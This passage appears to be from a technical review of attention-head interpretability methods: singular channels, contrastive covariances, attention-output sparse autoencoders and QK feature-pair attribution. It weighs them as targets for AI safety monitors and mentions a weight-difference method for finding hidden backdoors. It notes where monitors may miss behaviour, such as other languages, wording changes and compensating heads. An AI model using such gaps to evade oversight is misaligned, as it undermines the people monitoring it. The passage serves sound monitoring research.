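The main objection to using singular directions is that they must be perpendicular and cannot outnumber the head's dimensions, while features in superposition overlap and can be far more numerous. Overlap alone may do little harm. If two features have a cosine of 0.6, they are 53° apart, and a perpendicular pair of directions can match them to within about 18° each, a cosine of 0.95. The limit on the number of directions is a bigger problem, because if 256 features matter to a head with 128 channels, at least half of them cannot have a channel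 to themselves.

If a toy head has more query-key feature pairs than channels and the extra pairs share its weakest channel, the head cannot distinguish those pairs and may match the query feature of one with the key feature of another. In Pythia, the channels that contributed most to attention often had some of the smallest singular values. If trained models also put extra features in weak channels, some of the most active channels may each represent a mixture of features.

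The decomposition can also be ambiguous. If two channels have equal singular values, rotating both pairs of directions by the same angle gives the same matrix. If the values are nearly equal, a little fine-tuning can rotate the directions a lot while hardly changing what the head does.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid part of this problem by starting from a chosen feature. They compare query–key pairs that match in that feature with pairs that do not:

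```
ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs
```

A singular value decomposition of ΔC shows which of the head's dimensions handle the feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, took up one dimension. Other heads find which box contains an object. In these heads, the object's place in the list took up two or three of the 128 dimensions, and its identity took up nine or ten. Swapping these parts between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention to the wrong box.

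The method left part of the attention scores unexplained. In toy heads, it recovered the right number of dimensions only when the features fitted into the head without superposition. It also requires the researcher to know which feature to look for, so it is better suited to monitoring for a known danger than to searching for unknown ones.

### New prompts, different signals

A fixed list of channels also has to work on text that differs from the examples used to interpret them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace attention back to "signals", each of which is the output of one earlier component along one singular direction of a later head. Their method needs only one run of the model. It ranks the signals by their effect on an attention weight, then removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold.

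A language model then wrote a short description of each signal, based on texts where the signal was strong, and a language model judge checked the description against further examples. The descriptions fitted strong examples significantly better than random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. This test is lenient, because a vague description can pass it. The largest model had the lowest share, but three models from different families don't establish a trend with size. Even the largest is tiny compared with the systems that safety monitors have to cover.

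The signals also changed with the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, they depended strongly on whether the right name came before or after the other one. One name-copying head did the same job in both cases, but the combined signals it received on the query side had a negative cosine similarity across the two cases. The signals marked the second item of a pair when the right name came second, and were more general cues about sentence structure when it came first. In Pythia-160M, the wording mattered more than the order of the names.

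mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals were specific to one language. A monitor tuned to a direction found in English could therefore miss the same behaviour in Portuguese, even if the same head produced it.

### Features in attention outputs

Sparse autoencoders do not have these geometric restrictions, since their features can overlap and outnumber the dimensions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, placed the results r_i of all heads in a layer end to end and trained an autoencoder on the combined vector. Each feature direction d then has one slice per head, and the lengths of the slices show how strongly the feature is associated with each head:

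```
share of head h = |d_h| / Σ_m |d_m|
```

If a feature's slices for four heads have lengths of 3, 1, 0 and 0, its shares are 75%, 25%, 0% and 0%. On a particular text, the feature's activation (before the ReLU and leaving out constants) is also an exact sum of contributions from the heads.

Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most strongly associated with each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. They found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The true share may be lower, because one broad behaviour can involve features that look unrelated, as with the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5. They confirmed two roles for one head by ablation. Removing it increased the loss more than removing any other head in its layer, both on copying digits and on completing web links.

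The researchers also used the features to find differences between heads that seemed redundant. Two heads in layer 5 perform induction, but one does so mainly when at least two tokens in a row match earlier text. When the researchers shortened such matches to a single token, that head's average attention to the token it would normally copy from fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's average was still 0.43. A monitor that treated the two heads as interchangeable would miss this difference.

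To measure what the autoencoders lose, Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with its reconstruction. In GPT-2 Small, this raised the loss by between 1% and 24% as much as deleting the output did, depending on the layer. In the one layer of Gemma-2B they tested, the figure was 25%. Such autoencoders can also contain many dead features and cover weak directions poorly.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not explain why the model attended where it did. The vector r_i is an average of value vectors, weighted by attention weights the model has already computed. Researchers can trace a feature back to the positions its content came from, but only by treating the attention weights as fixed.

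### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with QK attribution, the method behind the feature pairs in HeadVis. With feature directions d and strengths f and g, the full formula also includes a constant b and the error e that the sparse autoencoder leaves at each position:

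```
x_i = Σ_a f_a d_a + b + e_i
x_j = Σ_c g_c d_c + b + e_j

score = Σ_a Σ_c f_a g_c (d_aᵀ W_QK d_c)    pairs of features
        + all terms that contain b, e_i or e_j
```

The terms add up exactly to the score, so researchers can rank them by size.

One case concerns how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks a statement. Asked to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow, it answers "Yes". If the question has "red" instead, it answers "No". The researchers expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, two sets of heads attend from the colour word back to "banana":

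| Heads | Yellow with banana | Red with banana | What the heads write when they attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score | Features for plausible properties |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score | Features for statements that don't fit |

To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one only in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to distinguish correct from incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23. The two types of head can also be told apart without using features, because the eigenvalues of their QK matrices are mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. Heads like these would be natural candidates for monitoring false statements,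 though the paper does not test such a monitor.

The method explains attention scores better than attention weights, because a feature pair that raises every position's score equally has no effect on the weights. Researchers therefore have to compare positions by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys also need an adjusted formula. The error terms sometimes hide important steps, and in one multiple-choice question they prevented the researchers from tracing how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

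Another difficulty is the number of terms, since an attention score can depend on a quadratic number of feature interactions (*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, 2025). With 64 active features at each position, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions. The features that determine where a head attends may also differ from the ones it copies, so a monitor may have to track both sets.

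Changing the model is one way to reduce the number of terms. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies a similar breakdown to a model with sparse attention. In one example, only a small set of heads carried the relevant information between two tokens. More heads may be involved in an ordinary model. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the other heads, so they suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

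### Comparing the monitoring targets

The costs below are calculations for Llama-3.1-8B, assuming dictionaries of 32,768 features:

| Target | Coverage | Main source of error | Extra multiplications per token | Stability on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular channels | A head's whole score or output | Channels that mix features or have no clear meaning | 128 to read one direction | Directions stay fixed until the weights change, but signals vary with wording and language |
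| Attention-output features | What a layer's heads write, but not why they attend | Imperfect reconstruction | 4,096 for one feature, 134 million for all features in a layer | Depends on the text used for training |
| Feature pairs | Attention scores, but not what the heads copy | Missing features and competition between positions | 134 million per layer for the dictionary, plus the pairs | Some heads recur across tasks, but on few examples |

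Reading singular channels takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the queries, keys and values. Reading every query-side and key-side direction of all 1,024 heads would take about 34 million multiplications per token, or 0.4% of the model's own computation. Running a full dictionary at all 32 layers would take about 4.3 billion, or more than half of the model's own computation, but a monitor that needs only a few features could avoid most of that.

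When labelled examples are available, a linear probe on a head's output is hard to beat, because it can learn any direction in the output space, including the singular ones. No single channel can therefore separate the two classes better than the best possible probe. Singular directions are more attractive for dangers that have no labelled examples, because they can be computed from the weights alone.

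Few safety monitors seem to use any of these targets. None of the studies described here tests a singular channel, attention-output feature or feature pair as a safety monitor. The head-based monitors AISA and BASIS use trained probes instead.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes the most closely related monitor. The monitor applies singular value decomposition to the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base model, not to the QK or OV matrix of a head. The strongest directions correspond to behaviours acquired during fine-tuning, and the monitor measures how closely new activations align with them. In models that developers had trained to forget certain topics, it detected those topics with up to 95.42% accuracy. The method doesn't need examples that resemble the unknown training data, so it can search for hidden backdoors. But it would probably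 miss an unsafe behaviour that the base model already had.
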